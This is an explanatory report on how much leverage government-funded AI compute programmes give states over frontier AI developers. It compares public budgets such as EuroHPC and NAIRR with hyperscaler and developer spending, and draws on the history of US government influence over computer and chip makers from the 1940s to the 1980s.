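# How much leverage public compute gives governments over frontier AI developers

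## What is public compute, and what would count as leverage?

Public compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) that a government owns, funds or subsidises and allocates to users. It includes national research clusters, time on shared supercomputers and vouchers for commercial cloud services. Governments have supplied supercomputers to scientists for decades. They later set up programmes for AI, largely because universities and small companies could not afford the machines that the biggest companies were using. Governments often attach conditions, which require recipients to do something, such as publish their results, or to refrain from something. Policy researchers disagree about whether such conditions could also steer frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the best capability available at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

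### Why AI takes clusters, and who has them

In *Computational Power and AI*, Vipra and Myers West use "compute" to mean chips plus the software, cabling, servers and cooling that let thousands of chips work together. Training a model means using a large body of data to adjust its parameters, which are billions of numerical values, until its outputs improve. Nearly all of that work is multiplication, and graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips can do many multiplications at once.

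Training a frontier model takes so much computation that developers have to use clusters of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so a single chip would need more than 600 years. At the same theoretical rate, 200,000 of them would need a little over a day. Real runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. To reduce that waiting, developers prefer to keep the chips close together on fast connections.

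Running a finished model, known as inference, takes far less computing per answer than training does, but it continues as long as people use the model. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and in 2025 it used about half its computing capacity for inference and half for research and training, according to estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs.

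Governments used to own the largest AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers some 500 systems and finds that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. In 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 AI chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and had 200,000. Over the same period, companies' share of total performance rose from under 40% to about 80%, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of existing capacity, and companies publish less about their machines than public owners do, so the true public share is probably even smaller.

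Building a cluster is expensive and slow. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a cluster of 100,000 chips, the working size at the frontier in 2026, requires three to five billion dollars of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers, chips and power equipment). It also draws 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid, and power and cooling equipment can take years to arrive. The industry is therefore interested in time to power, which is the time from approving a data center project to running its chips.

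Most of the world's AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest cloud data centers. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To compare different chips, analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit equals one Nvidia H100. A newer Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 counts as 2.3. The table lists Epoch AI's median estimates of the capacity five developers were using in December 2025, along with the main source of that capacity. These estimates have wide margins of error. Google DeepMind's capacity could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

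| Developer | Capacity in use (H100-equivalents) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Part of Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Mostly Meta's own fleet |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | Mostly its own data centers |

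So a developer can build its own data centers, use a parent company's or rent computing capacity. Small customers rent by the GPU-hour, the use of one AI chip for one hour, while frontier developers sign contracts for years ahead. According to its stock market filing, Anthropic has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The filing also includes plans for Anthropic's own data centers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

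Contracts like these are evidence of enormous demand for computing capacity, which helps a government with chips to offer. But a developer that has already committed to paying for its main supply cannot save that money by moving to a public machine, so public compute would have to be worth having in addition to that supply.

### What governments provide

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, offers the most widely useful classification of public compute programmes. Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts and sorted the programmes into four types.

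The oldest form of public compute is the general-purpose supercomputer that a government provides directly. The US Department of Energy runs supercomputers at its national laboratories for science ranging from weather forecasting to Covid-19 research, and gives outside researchers time on them through a programme called INCITE. Such machines take many years to plan and do not always suit AI. Britain's ARCHER2, for example, has only conventional processors, which are poor at training AI models.

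Direct AI-focused provision means that a government provides machines it has equipped with AI chips from the start, such as Britain's AI Research Resource. Its users are mainly academics, whom the government selects on research merit.

In decentralised provision, public money supports many smaller sites instead of a few large ones. China has gone furthest with this approach. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) reports that Chinese cities have opened more than 30 "intelligent computing centers", while the central government tries to join local capacity into a national network.

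Under market-based provision, private companies own the hardware. In the IndiaAI Mission, for example, approved users choose chips or cloud services from commercial suppliers, and the Indian government pays part of the cost and checks that nobody resells the subsidised capacity. This approach is quicker than building public facilities, but Davies and Vipra note that it gives public bodies less control over the infrastructure and how it is used.

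The boundaries between categories of public compute are loose. Davies and Vipra count the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time and software, as direct AI-focused provision. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) classify programmes by the government's relation to private firms. They call the pilot outsourced provision because companies donate most of what it hands out. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the donors. The second label is more useful for judging leverage, since a government can hardly put pressure on a company by threatening to withhold what that company gave it.

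*Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) found that the most common conditions on access were open publication and particular licences. Some governments also set rules on safety or on how recipients develop their systems. Few ask for a share of profits or limit commercial use, which fits programmes that mostly fund basic research. The European Union's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, lets companies use its machines for open research if they commit to publishing their findings. Universities do this routinely, but it could be a serious burden for a company whose value lies in unpublished methods.

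### Three tests of leverage

Leverage here means the ability to make a developer do something by offering or withholding something it wants. The action must be burdensome for the developer, and one it would not otherwise take.

**The developer wants the resource.** Public capacity can be too small, too old or too awkward for a developer to want it. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that AI companies prefer flexible access on demand to bidding for time on a large shared system. Nagar and Eaves put the whole NAIRR pilot at roughly 5,000 H100s, less than a third of one percent of what OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025. A frontier developer might still want a small machine for something that comes with it, such as access to government scientists or data, but then the computing is no longer the main reason.

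**The developer cannot get an equally good deal elsewhere.** A government's leverage depends on the developer's outside option, the best it can get if it refuses the deal on offer. A company may badly want 50,000 chips and still have no reason to accept a government's terms if a cloud company will rent it the same chips next month. The comparison has to cover price, delivery date, reliability and any conditions attached, since free computing time that arrives a year late may be worth less to a developer than expensive time now.

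**It changes its conduct because of the condition.** Suppose a government requires safety testing of anyone who uses its cluster, and a developer that already tests its models signs up. The government can report full compliance even though the condition changed nothing. Economists use the term additionality for the part of a recipient's conduct that the condition caused, beyond what the recipient would have done anyway. A related problem is adverse selection, in which an offer's terms tend to attract the parties it was least meant to reach. A testing rule attracts careful developers, who lose little by accepting it, and deters careless ones, who have the most to lose.

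An example from outside public compute shows what leverage looks like. The United Arab Emirates wanted American chips for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get them. It probably would not have accepted those limits otherwise. However, the recipient was a state rather than a developer, and the US government supplied no computers. Its power to license exports of privately made chips put it in a much stronger position than a government with some computers to lend.

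### Offers and laws

A developer can refuse a conditional offer and lose only what was offered. How much a government can ask in return is therefore limited by how much better the offer is than the developer's alternatives. A law doesn't have this limit, because a company cannot decline it and carry on as before, though it can challenge the law in court, lobby against it or try to move abroad.

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. No plausible grant of computing time would have persuaded a company to do that to its own customers. Congress may go further, as three frontier AI bills pending in December 2026 would let the government block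 dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Laws can also work through compute, so they are easy to confuse with leverage from public compute. Belfield proposes that only developers that submit to oversight should be allowed to gather the large concentrations of advanced chips that frontier training needs. He presents access to chips as an incentive to take part, and in a sense it is. But the chips would be privately owned, and a developer that refused oversight would have no lawful way to get enough of them. The government would in effect have removed the developer's outside option. Public compute doesn't give the government that power, because developers can still turn to commercial cloud companies whatever happens on the national cluster.

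A government may offer compute while holding a law in reserve, and a company may accept modest terms today to avoid harsher ones later. In that case, at least some of the government's leverage comes from the threat of regulation rather than the compute.

### Two expectations

People who expect public compute to give governments leverage point first to scarcity. Chips have at times been so scarce that even Microsoft, which rents them to others, listed their availability as a risk in its annual report, as Vipra and Myers West noted. Anthropic now rents capacity from SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it. If companies will go to a rival for chips, they might go to a government. Another argument is that, in fairness, taxpayers who buy the machines are entitled to ask for something back. A contract can also be quicker to write than a statute. Davies and Vipra suggest that users publish their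 findings and share trained models, and that facilities consider requiring safety tests. They call public compute a "key lever" over how AI develops and whom it serves. But their hopes rest largely on opening the field to researchers and smaller firms, and they say that public compute cannot undo the market's concentration without other measures such as competition policy.

Sceptics expect frontier developers to decline public compute. These companies own clusters, belong to groups that own them, or have contracts with several cloud providers, and they would lose far more than a university would from a duty to publish or share models. On this view, the conditions would fall on those with no other source of compute. Nagar and Eaves observe that universities cannot afford to buy or rent enough chips for advanced work, so a public programme has real power over them, but safety advocates seldom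 worry about what universities do.

The sceptical view is consistent with big companies using public machines, which they may do if the terms are light enough. Davies and Vipra warn that large technology companies could train and run models on public systems while keeping all the value. A government eager to have a famous developer on its cluster could bring this about by waiving the conditions that were supposed to give it influence.

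## How large are public compute budgets beside private spending?

Private spending is fairly easy to measure because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft report their capital expenditure every quarter. Together they spent just over $210 billion from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Google $51.4 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. The four expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in all of 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they forecast in January, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

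The big technology companies are close to the limit of what they can pay for out of earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, was about $62 billion over the year to September, 70% less than the year before. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. But Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, and Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

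### The developers' contracts

OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips, so most of their spending is through long contracts. In its November filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations running to 2045, mostly for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic has guaranteed $276 billion in cloud payments, with $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Sean notes that Anthropic pays only as these suppliers deliver capacity. Forlini lists two other large items: up to $120.5 billion for chips owned by SpaceX, and $125.2 billion in rent on data centers that partners will run for Anthropic alone.

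OpenAI has made no such filing, so outsiders have to piece its contracts together. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in OpenAI contracts, including about $300 billion for Oracle and $250 billion for Microsoft. The total uses the contracts' face value and includes "up to" amounts that OpenAI may never spend. A July 2026 company presentation put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In February OpenAI had given investors a target of around $600 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Epoch AI puts the figure for 2026 alone at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before.

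Adding these sums to the $720 billion would count the same chips twice. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Amazon has already bought them and reported the purchase as capital expenditure. Anthropic's payments cover that cost over several years, along with electricity and Amazon's profit.

Some of the contracts do lead to construction outside the four companies, by Oracle, SpaceX and smaller cloud firms. For those contracts, we should add what the supplier spends on building, which is less than the rent the developer pays. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total capital expenditure on AI chips and data centers at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026. The contracts still show how much of this capacity two developers have reserved.

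### The public programmes

The EU's EuroHPC programme has a budget of about 7 billion euros for 2021 to 2027, or one billion a year. That pays for conventional scientific computing as well as AI. In late 2024 the EU added the AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with support for startups and industry. Nagar and Eaves report a plan for 15 of them by 2026, with nine new supercomputers that would triple EuroHPC's capacity for AI. (The gigafactories that the EU has proposed since then would be much larger.)

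Pilz and colleagues recorded about 50,000 H100-equivalents in the whole EU in March 2025, counting public and private machines together. Their dataset misses most private systems, but governments tend to publicise theirs, so EuroHPC probably had fewer than 50,000. Even if it had owned all of them, tripling its capacity would give it 150,000, less than a tenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power also tripled in 2025 alone, so the EuroHPC expansion would do little more than match one year of growth elsewhere.

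The NAIRR pilot in the United States is far smaller. Nagar and Eaves put it at roughly 5,000 H100s, converted from an estimated 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They must have assumed a fairly low speed for each chip, since at 10¹⁵ operations a second the total would be under 4,000, but the difference hardly matters at this scale. Companies donate much of the capacity, so the chips' replacement cost is a better guide to the pilot's size than its own budget. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus cost $7 billion with their servers and networking, or $35,000 each. At that price, 5,000 would cost $175 million. In January 2023, a federal task force recommended a full NAIRR costing $2.6 billion over six years.

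The US government owns larger machines. The Department of Energy's Frontier and El Capitan cost about $600 million each. In March 2025, El Capitan's performance was equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, or 22% of that of xAI's Colossus. But the department built these machines for its own scientific and security work, and outside researchers can use only some of them, for part of the time.

Britain's AI Research Resource is close to the NAIRR pilot in size. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Canada's 2024 federal budget promised C$2 billion over five years for AI computing, some of it to help companies pay for commercial capacity. If all of that money went to hardware, it would buy around 40,000 chips at the Colossus price.

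The table compares public compute budgets with private spending, converting at $1.15 per euro, $1.30 per pound and $0.73 per Canadian dollar. The entries come from different dates, and the public budgets cover more than AI chips, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

| Spender | Dollars per year | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion (capital expenditure, 2026) | About 14 million, including Oracle's (end of 2025) |
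| Anthropic | $70.7 billion (due in the year to September 2027) | 1.2 million in use (end of 2025) |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion (compute, 2026) | 1.7 million in use (end of 2025) |
| EuroHPC | $1.2 billion (average, 2021–27) | Probably under 50,000 (March 2025) |
| NAIRR | $0.4 billion (proposed in 2023 for the full version) | About 5,000 (pilot, 2025) |
| Canada's programme | $0.3 billion (average over five years) | About 40,000 if all the money bought hardware |
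| UK AI Research Resource | $0.3 billion (one-off cost of its largest machine) | About 5,400 (largest machine only) |

Google owned the equivalent of around 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, a thousand times the capacity of the NAIRR pilot, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The four companies' spending of $210 billion in a quarter comes to $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of EuroHPC's seven-year budget, about $8 billion, in three and a half days.

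The growth of private compute makes the gap harder to close. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. On average, OpenAI added about 3,700 a day, which matches the capacity of the NAIRR pilot about every 32 hours.

### How the public share fell

Governments had most of the recorded capacity as late as 2019, and the best evidence for what happened next is the study by Pilz and colleagues. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", covering 2019 to early 2025 in successive twelve-day windows, and added searches for individual countries. They used a language model to extract system names and chip counts from the results, then checked the candidates by hand. They also used company announcements and the Top500, a long-running ranking of supercomputers.

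To qualify, a system had to be on a single campus, use chips suited to training AI, and start up with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading machine at the time. The researchers classed each system as private if a company owned it and public if a government or university did. A third class covered systems with owners from both sectors and private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government.

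Public machines kept improving while companies' share doubled to 80%. The performance of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the leading company systems. Epoch AI found similar rates for all installed capacity, 1.8-fold a year in the public sector and 2.7-fold in the private sector. At that rate, public capacity grew roughly 34-fold in six years, but the public sector still lost most of its share because the ratio of private to public capacity was doubling in less than two years.

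Pilz and colleagues attribute the change to the commercial value of AI. Governments bought a few machines for research, on budgets that rose slowly. Companies found that bigger clusters produced models they could sell, and the sales funded still bigger clusters. Companies also needed dozens of installations to serve their users, and national laboratories have no such users.

The dataset's coverage is low. It includes about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's, and the researchers warn that adding a single system can noticeably shift the distribution.

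Epoch AI's newer ownership estimates avoid this weakness by starting from chip sales, which include the chips in unannounced clusters. The group estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, then divides them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centers.

By this method, buyers worldwide had acquired roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though not all were running yet. Google had 5 million, a quarter of the total, and almost 4 million of those came from chips it designed itself. Meta had 2.3 million. Chinese companies had just over 5% of the total, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

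These figures have no separate category for governments. Epoch AI attributes 71% of the total to the five biggest hyperscalers, and subtracting Chinese buyers and xAI as well leaves about a fifth. Governments and universities share that fifth with smaller cloud companies and every other business that buys AI chips. The public share in 2025 was therefore below 20%, as Pilz and colleagues also found, and may have been much lower.

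### What the comparison leaves out

Capital expenditure pays for much more than AI chips. Google put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which last around six years, and 35% into data centers, which can last as long as forty. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion, and the company also buys warehouses and vehicles for its retail business. If only half of the four companies' spending went on AI hardware, EuroHPC's budget would cover a week of that hardware spending, compared with three and a half days of their total spending.

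The private figures also omit some spending. Meta will pay only a fifth of the $41 billion cost of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas and will then lease the buildings, so most of that construction may never appear in its capital expenditure. Such corrections might change the ratio by a factor of two or three, but the four companies outspend EuroHPC by more than 600 to one, so the conclusion would still hold.

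The second, more serious problem is that much of the private capacity isn't used for frontier models. About half of Google's computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, and some of the rest is used to choose advertisements and rank search results. Google DeepMind itself had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is 300 times the NAIRR pilot rather than a thousand times. The pilot is still only about 0.6% of the half of OpenAI's capacity that did research and training.

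A government's bargaining power also depends on how much computing capacity frontier developers are not using. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Hyperscalers own much of the rest, and all of them except Meta rent out chips as a main line of business. A developer that turns down a government's offer can rent from them instead if it can outbid their current customers.

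This reserve may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working capacity between them. An illustration by Epoch AI starts them at 20% and assumes their capacity quadruples every year while the world's total triples. Within five years, they would be using about 80% of the total. After that, chip production would limit their growth, and an extra block of chips from any owner would be harder to replace.

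National totals can also be misleading because no developer is offered all of a country's public compute. The NAIRR pilot divides its 5,000 H100-equivalents among researchers across the United States, so any single project gets a small fraction. A government's bargaining power depends on how much capacity one developer could get, relative to what it already has.

Anthropic had 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To add 5% to that, a government would need 60,000, which is twelve times the whole pilot and more than Pilz and colleagues recorded in the EU in March 2025. At the Colossus price, the hardware would cost about $2.1 billion. A large state could afford this, but it would have to give one company more than EuroHPC spends in total in a year, and then keep paying. If Anthropic's capacity quadrupled in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, the same 60,000 would add little more than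 1%.

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company said this compute cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts. So it wants more chips than its main suppliers have delivered, and it will pay a premium to get them soon. EuroHPC's average budget for three months is less than $300 million, which would have covered about 6% of Anthropic's short-term compute spending that quarter.

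## How did governments lose their hold over computing after the 1950s?

In the 1950s, the US government dominated computing, as companies do now. It paid for roughly three-quarters of the American computer field before 1960, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). By the late 1970s it was a minor customer for computers and chips, and its later attempts to steer their makers mostly failed. The United States is the best case to study because its armed forces ran by far the world's largest computer programme.

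The government was mainly a buyer in those years, whereas public compute makes it a supplier. The bargaining problem is similar, though, because a seller that can't agree terms with the government can turn to its other customers.

### A refusal in 1945

During the Second World War, the US Army paid almost $800,000 for ENIAC, the country's first fully electronic digital computer, to calculate artillery firing tables. The navy had a larger and more secret programme for breaking codes. According to *Military Roots*, a chapter of Kenneth Flamm's *Creating the Computer* (1988), a navy laboratory at National Cash Register, an office-machine maker in Ohio, grew from 20 people to 1,100 and built about 1,200 codebreaking machines.

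When the war ended, the navy asked NCR to keep supplying it. NCR refused because it wanted to return to its profitable office equipment business. A group of naval officers then sought investors for a new supplier, but 17 companies turned them down. They eventually found a backer with navy connections, and the navy bent its contracting rules to give the new firm, Engineering Research Associates (ERA), work without competition.

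Through 1952, ERA made an estimated 80% of the computers sold in the United States, by value. It needed the navy's permission to sell a commercial version of its first general-purpose machine. The navy therefore had great power over ERA, which it had more or less created, but it had none over an established company that preferred other work.

Most early computer makers were closer to ERA's position. About 80 organisations built computers in the United States during the 1950s, and Flamm finds that most had their first machines paid for by the armed forces or their contractors. Federal funds also covered 59% of computer research at seven larger firms, including IBM, General Electric and AT&T, from 1949 to 1959, according to Mowery (2011) in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*.

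### SAGE and IBM

The biggest contract of the period was for SAGE, an air-defence system that the US Air Force commissioned after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. Radar stations sent data over telephone lines to more than 20 centres, where computers tracked aircraft and helped officers direct fighters towards intruders. Each centre had two computers, one running and one ready to take over. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the system and chose IBM in 1952 to work on the computers.

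IBM built 56 of them and earned more than $500 million, according to the National Research Council, or about $9 million each. IBM's own history of the project gives a price of $30 million each, which would total $1.7 billion. The lower figure is safer because it comes from published histories that the council cites.

IBM also puts SAGE at 80% of its computing revenue from 1952 to 1955. Over the whole decade, SAGE and work on the B-52 bomber brought in more than half of IBM's domestic computing revenue, according to *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971 part 1* (1980), a history from the government's antitrust case that is favourable to IBM. These figures exclude IBM's very profitable business in punched-card accounting machines, so the Air Force could have damaged IBM's computer business by cancelling SAGE but could not have put the company out of business.

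IBM still took large risks to get the work. Its president, Thomas Watson Jr., agreed on a handshake with MIT's project leader to build a factory before he had a production contract, according to the website History of Computer Communications. At the peak, 7,000 to 8,000 employees worked on SAGE, and executives worried about what would happen if the Air Force cancelled it halfway.

IBM accepted the risk because it expected to use the results elsewhere. In a 1954 internal analysis, it predicted that SAGE would improve its commercial computers, save it research money and put it ahead of competitors. This proved correct. IBM learned to mass-produce magnetic-core memory, a fast and reliable way to store data, and put it into the commercial computers it announced that year. The Air Force was therefore paying for much of the commercial business that later made IBM independent of it.

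The IBM 650, a smaller computer first delivered in 1954, shows how quickly governments lost their hold. IBM's sales department expected to sell none at the planned price. Another department forecast 200 sales, mostly to scientists and engineers, and the company's Washington office added 50 for defence users. Flamm thinks the promise of those 50 was crucial to IBM's decision to produce the machine. IBM went on to make about 1,800, so the 50 forecast for defence users would have been less than 3% of production. IBM sold more than 12,000 of its next successful small computer, the 1401.

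By 1963, federal contracts paid for about 35% of IBM's research and development, down from more than half in the 1950s. The share fell much further in the late 1960s, even though the dollar amount was still rising. History of Computer Communications reports that IBM's revenue in 1967 was $5.3 billion, about ten times what it had earned from SAGE in total. By then, federal installations made up no more than a tenth of the computers in the United States.

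### Two supercomputers for the weapons laboratories

Nuclear weapons designers wanted faster computers than any business needed. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission's Livermore laboratory in California asked for bids on a new supercomputer that had to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes, the bulky glass switches in earlier computers. The National Research Council considers that this requirement alone advanced the state of the art.

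Only IBM and Remington Rand bid. Remington Rand won with a price of $3.5 million and an early delivery date, then delivered the machine, called LARC, 27 months late. J. Presper Eckert, who had helped design ENIAC and worked for the company, said in court that one reason was the transfer of engineers from LARC to the UNIVAC II, a commercial computer that was also in trouble. The company had given the Atomic Energy Commission other reasons, such as poor parts from suppliers and a shortage of money. Even with a demanding contract, a government laboratory could not make a supplier keep its best people on the job when the supplier wanted them for a commercial product.

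IBM offered its rejected design to Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, which accepted it in November 1956. Los Alamos would pay $3.5 million for the machine, known as Stretch. IBM expected to spend $15 million on engineering and $4.5 million on building the first one. It delivered Stretch in 1961 and halved the price because of complaints that the machine had missed its performance goals. *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971 part 1* includes an estimate that IBM lost $40.7 million in total.

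Los Alamos offered $3.5 million and IBM spent several times as much, but this is weak evidence of the laboratory's leverage. IBM had already decided that it needed transistors, and it took the contract partly to get help with the cost. The executive who argued for the deal also expected to sell 20 to 30 more machines. IBM built only eight in all, but it reused the technology in its commercial computers of the 1960s. Los Alamos probably influenced how the machine worked and when IBM built it, but it is much less clear that IBM would have stayed out of transistor computers without the contract.

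### Integrated circuits

The government's share of the market fell even faster in integrated circuits, chips that combine many transistors on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented one in 1958. The armed forces paid for little of his research, but the company knew the military would buy a successful product. Mowery compares the prospect of those orders to a prize. Early uses included the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft, which needed small, light guidance computers.

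The table gives the government's share of US integrated circuit sales, from Mowery's figures. The last column multiplies that share by total sales.

| Year | Total US sales | Government share | Government purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $4 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | 55% | $43 million |
| 1969 | $413 million | 36% | $149 million |
| 1974 | $1,204 million | 20% | $241 million |
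| 1978 | $2,080 million | 10% | $208 million |

The government spent about 50 times as much on integrated circuits in 1978 as in 1962, before adjusting for inflation. Its share fell because other buyers' spending grew from nothing to almost $1.9 billion. Computer makers already accounted for 35% of sales in 1965. Military orders had helped bring in these other buyers. The cost of making a chip fell by 20 to 30% each time cumulative production doubled, so early government purchases paid for much of the learning that made chips cheap enough for businesses.

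### What the main customer could demand

While the government was the main customer, it got more than products built to its specifications. The clearest example is the second-source rule, under which the armed forces required a supplier to arrange for another American company to make an identical part. They wanted missile programmes to continue even if one chip factory had problems or closed. To comply, firms gave competitors their designs and enough manufacturing knowledge to make the part.

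The rule requiring chip makers to share their production methods with a competitor meets the tests of leverage better than SAGE or Stretch. Sharing these methods is expensive, and few companies would do it without being paid. Chip makers accepted the rule because they had few customers besides the government in the early 1960s.

The Pentagon also influenced software. In 1959 it brought together experts from government, universities and industry to define a common programming language for business, which became COBOL. It then required that the general-purpose computers it bought support COBOL and that contractors write business programs in it. The Pentagon bought so much custom software that manufacturers and programmers adopted the language widely, including for civilian work.

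Some funding conditions met less resistance. The army and navy helped pay for a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton on the condition that the institute send its working drawings to five other laboratories so they could build copies. Research institutes generally want others to use their work, so this condition was easy to accept, as are the publication rules on today's academic clusters.

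The government got most patent licensing through antitrust suits. AT&T, whose researchers had invented the transistor, was sued in 1949. It settled in 1956 and licensed its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates. IBM settled a separate suit the same year and also had to license its patents cheaply. The armed forces had encouraged AT&T to spread the technology and paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a 1951 conference on it. But the antitrust suit also gave the company a strong reason to appear generous.

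That legal power lasted after the government had become a small customer. In 1968, when the federal government had no more than a tenth of the country's computers, IBM decided to sell its software and services separately from its computers. Mowery attributes the decision partly to the threat of another antitrust case. The change helped independent software companies to grow.

### Trying to steer a commercial market

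By the 1970s, chips made to military specifications often performed worse than commercial ones, although they could withstand more heat and vibration. Military procurement was slower than commercial product development. In 1980 the Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme (VHSIC) to close the gap. It paid commercial chip makers to work with equipment manufacturers and defence contractors on fast chips for weapons.

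The Pentagon planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years on its Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme. The programme lasted ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. Mowery sees this as proof of how little influence the government had left. Even the final cost averaged only about $90 million a year, or about 4% of US integrated circuit sales in 1978, and the market kept growing. Still, VHSIC is weak evidence by itself, because ambitious weapons programmes often run late for reasons unrelated to the government's share of the market.

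SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American companies founded in 1987, is a more useful comparison. Its members had more than 80% of the country's chip production capacity and were losing ground to Japanese manufacturers. The federal government paid half of the $200 million annual budget. Members originally planned to share manufacturing knowledge, much as the second-source rule had once forced chip makers to do. But they would not share it with direct competitors, so SEMATECH turned to helping their equipment suppliers. Members did not always buy the resulting equipment.

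Public money was enough to get chip makers to join a consortium in the 1980s, but not to get them to make the concessions they had made in the 1960s. By 1987, a company that refused would have lost only some help with research, whereas in the 1960s it would have lost most of its sales.

Software provides a similar pair of cases in COBOL and Ada. In 1984 the Pentagon introduced Ada, a programming language that it wanted all its contractors to use. It hoped that commercial developers would adopt Ada too, as they had adopted COBOL, but few did. The Pentagon's spending on software had grown more than thirtyfold since the mid-1960s, after adjusting for inflation, but the commercial market had grown faster. Ada also had to compete with a huge stock of existing programs in other languages, a problem that COBOL had barely faced, so the Pentagon's smaller share of the market may explain only part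 of Ada's failure.

### Market share or technical lead?

One explanation is that the government had influence because it led the technology, and lost that influence when companies caught up. The weapons laboratories certainly knew more than most customers about what a fast computer should do. The military's technical lead and its market share declined over much the same period, so their effects are hard to separate.

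A few cases suggest that a supplier's other customers mattered more than the government's expertise or research funding. In 1945 the navy knew more about electronic codebreaking machines than almost anyone, but NCR still left. In the early 1960s the government had paid for little of the work behind the integrated circuit, but it could impose the second-source rule because it was the only large buyer. LARC's maker delayed the machine for the sake of a commercial product, even though the government still paid for most of the industry's research at the time. The government's share of the whole market mattered less than what the particular company could earn elsewhere.

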